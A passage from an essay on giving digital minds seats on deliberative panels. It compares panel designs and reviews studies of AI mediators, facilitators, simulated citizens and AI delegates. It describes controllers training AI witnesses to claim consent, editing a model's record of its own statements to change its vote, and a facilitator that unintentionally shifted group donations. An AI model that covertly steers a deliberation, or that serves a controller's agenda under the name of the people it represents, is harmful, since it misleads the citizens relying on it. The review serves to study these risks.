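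| Human panel with digital witnesses or trustees | Humans hold every seat | Controllers can alter witnesses, and lobbyists can bribe trustees | Firms can shape the testimony | Trustees need a right of appeal |
| Mixed oversight jury | Courts exclude minds whose controllers have a stake | Briefly serving jurors are harder to reach | Opposing advocates answer each other | The jury can cancel one decision |

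In a mixed panel, humans and digital minds can question each other directly. But on a panel of 100 humans and 50 digital minds, if all the digital minds vote together, they need only 26 human votes to pass a measure that most humans oppose, whether a controller directs them or they honestly agree. Independent digital minds would gain influence whenever humans were divided, but 76 humans could still outvote them and take away their rights.

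Two separate panels would solve both problems, since the human panel would reject such a measure and digital minds could veto an attack on their rights. This is the strongest protection of the four for independent digital minds, but it could work against dependent ones, because owners who benefit from existing rules need only a veto to keep them. Suppose the human panel passes a law that forbids owners to delete a digital mind without its consent. A firm that controls most of the digital panel could make it reject the law, supposedly on behalf of the minds the law would protect.

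The state could limit the digital panel's veto to laws on matters such as deletion and copying. But a tax on computing power also affects how many minds can run, so a court would have to decide which laws the veto covered, and controllers would hire lawyers to argue for a broad reading.

If humans hold all the seats, controllers get no votes, but they can still influence the evidence. A firm could train a digital witness to tell the panel that it enjoys its work and doesn't mind deletion. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a mind's consent is not a reliable safeguard, particularly when somebody has engineered that consent. A human trustee could represent digital minds more reliably, much as a guardian speaks for a young child in court. She could interview minds from many firms and examine how each firm trained them.

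She might still misjudge what is good for a mind so unlike her own. The members might also ignore her, especially if digital minds were competing for their jobs. A right to demand written reasons and appeal to a court would help. But this design disadvantages independent digital minds the most, because none of them would have a vote.

Oversight juries would give digital minds a small share of power over a narrow question. If nine humans and three digital minds were judging whether a ministry favoured one bidder for a data centre, the digital jurors could read every email in the file overnight and show the humans which mattered. Even if a firm controlled all three, it would need four of the nine humans for a majority. The court would dismiss any juror whose controller had bid for the contract, but if a few firms ran most digital minds and bid for most contracts, the jury might have no digital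 members left. Digital minds would gain a chance to expose favours done for their owners, but they couldn't use a jury to write new protections for themselves.

The choice of panel therefore depends largely on whether inspectors can detect a controller's interference. As long as they can't, a human panel with well-funded trustees leaves the fewest votes for the wealthy to capture, and a jury with a human majority adds little risk. If inspectors could reliably show that digital minds were independent, denying them a veto over laws on their own survival would be much harder to justify.

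In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under what conditions AI systems should have votes. They might process more information than human voters or speak for future generations. Lebrun weighs these possible benefits against the danger of manipulation and the principle that citizens should be able to demand reasons from those with power, and to take that power away. A trustee's power is easier to take away than a digital legislator's, since a court could dismiss her.

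### Where AI already enters deliberation

AI systems already take part in some deliberations, mostly as mediators or stand-ins for people. In 2024 a team led by Michael Henry Tessler published trials of the Habermas Machine, a mediator built from language models. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Participants write their opinions, and one model drafts many group statements. Another predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner. Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the machine revises it.

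Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. After the criticism stage, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight. The designers can adjust how it combines the rankings, which could protect minorities but would also give its owner a way to favour one side.

In later experiments, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports that 879 people, in groups of three, were asked to divide real donations among charities. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more equal. One kind of facilitator also lowered the average share for a women's charity by 5.5 percentage points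 compared with groups without a facilitator. Parisi and colleagues suspect that the facilitators gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. They hadn't designed the study to test for such shifts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This shift was unintended, but a company that supplied a panel's facilitator could try to produce one deliberately.

Other researchers have replaced the citizens with simulated ones. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to recreate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. They used each of six language models to simulate 498 citizens, based on real respondents' records. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57% to 59%. The simulated citizens' support started between 29% and 89%, depending on the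 model, and all six groups ended with a majority against. The final results were roughly the same when the simulated citizens couldn't see one another's arguments, so discussion explained little of the change.

In a separate survey test, pairs of simulated citizens with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same two policy options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for pairs of real people. If a company claimed that a simulated panel represented public opinion, the panel's answers would mostly reflect the model's response patterns.

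Jang and colleagues also gave the simulated citizens an argument against their current view. Fewer of them switched sides when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label, but between 81% and 93% switched when it was labelled as coming from their own previous turn. If digital minds reacted the same way, a controller could change a member's vote by editing its record of what it had said.

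AI delegates are supposed to speak for particular people. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen a delegate that would vote on each law according to that citizen's views. Nobody could buy extra delegates, but whoever supplied them could influence millions of votes at once. Lavi worries about direct manipulation of the delegates, and about whether leaders powerful enough to set up such a system would give up their power to it.

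In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a more modest version on a public website where AI agents gave opinions for absent users. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions varied more when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic, though the study had only 33 of these to compare. An agent that skips the interview may be presenting the model's opinion as the user's.

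Lazar and Manuali (2024) conclude in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models should not be used in formal democratic decisions. People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, but if a model turns everyone's views into a verdict, the losers can't check its reasoning or be sure that nobody tampered with it. Some of their other doubts, such as how well models summarise long documents, concern older systems, but this objection applies however capable the model is. The objection is stronger against an AI mediator that produces the final decision than against a digital member who casts one vote that everyone can count. Lazar and Manuali would still let models moderate informal debate and help citizens find information.

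A digital member could also be far more persuasive than the humans beside it. Ordinary differences in income didn't move human groups towards the views of their richer members, but a member that has read far more than they have and rehearsed against copies of them may have more influence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people might need special interfaces or guardian AIs when they deal with extremely persuasive systems. A guardian AI would itself need an independent controller. A panel could also require digital members to argue in writing and give their opponents time to reply.

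### The power to stop production

A panel could solve all these problems and still have to give way to whoever controls the economy. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why in his 1982 essay *The Market as Prison*. Governments in market economies rely on businesses to invest and hire, but generally can't order them to. If a reform lowers expected profits, businesses invest less, people lose their jobs, and the officials responsible may lose office. This can happen without businesses conspiring or even making a threat. The New York Review of Books reports that Lindblom thought people exaggerated the contrast between markets, which supposedly disperse power, and politics, which concentrates it.

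Selection by lot removes part of this pressure, because a member who can't stand for re-election has no office to lose. But she may still care about people who would lose their jobs. If a tax on computing power would close factories, that is a good reason to hesitate, and no rule against bribery could or should stop her from considering it.

Digital minds could make this power much greater. When an ordinary company stops investing, a competitor may take its place, and workers who want to strike have to persuade one another and give up their wages. But suppose that one firm's minds did 60% of a country's work. The firm could stop most of that country's work in an afternoon. It would lose revenue, but if hospitals and food deliveries depended on its minds, it might get its way just by threatening to do this.

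A perfectly drawn panel of humans and independent digital minds might then reasonably drop the tax. It could instead vote to break up the firm, or to build public computers that could keep essential services running. But the firm could threaten to stop work before either plan took effect.
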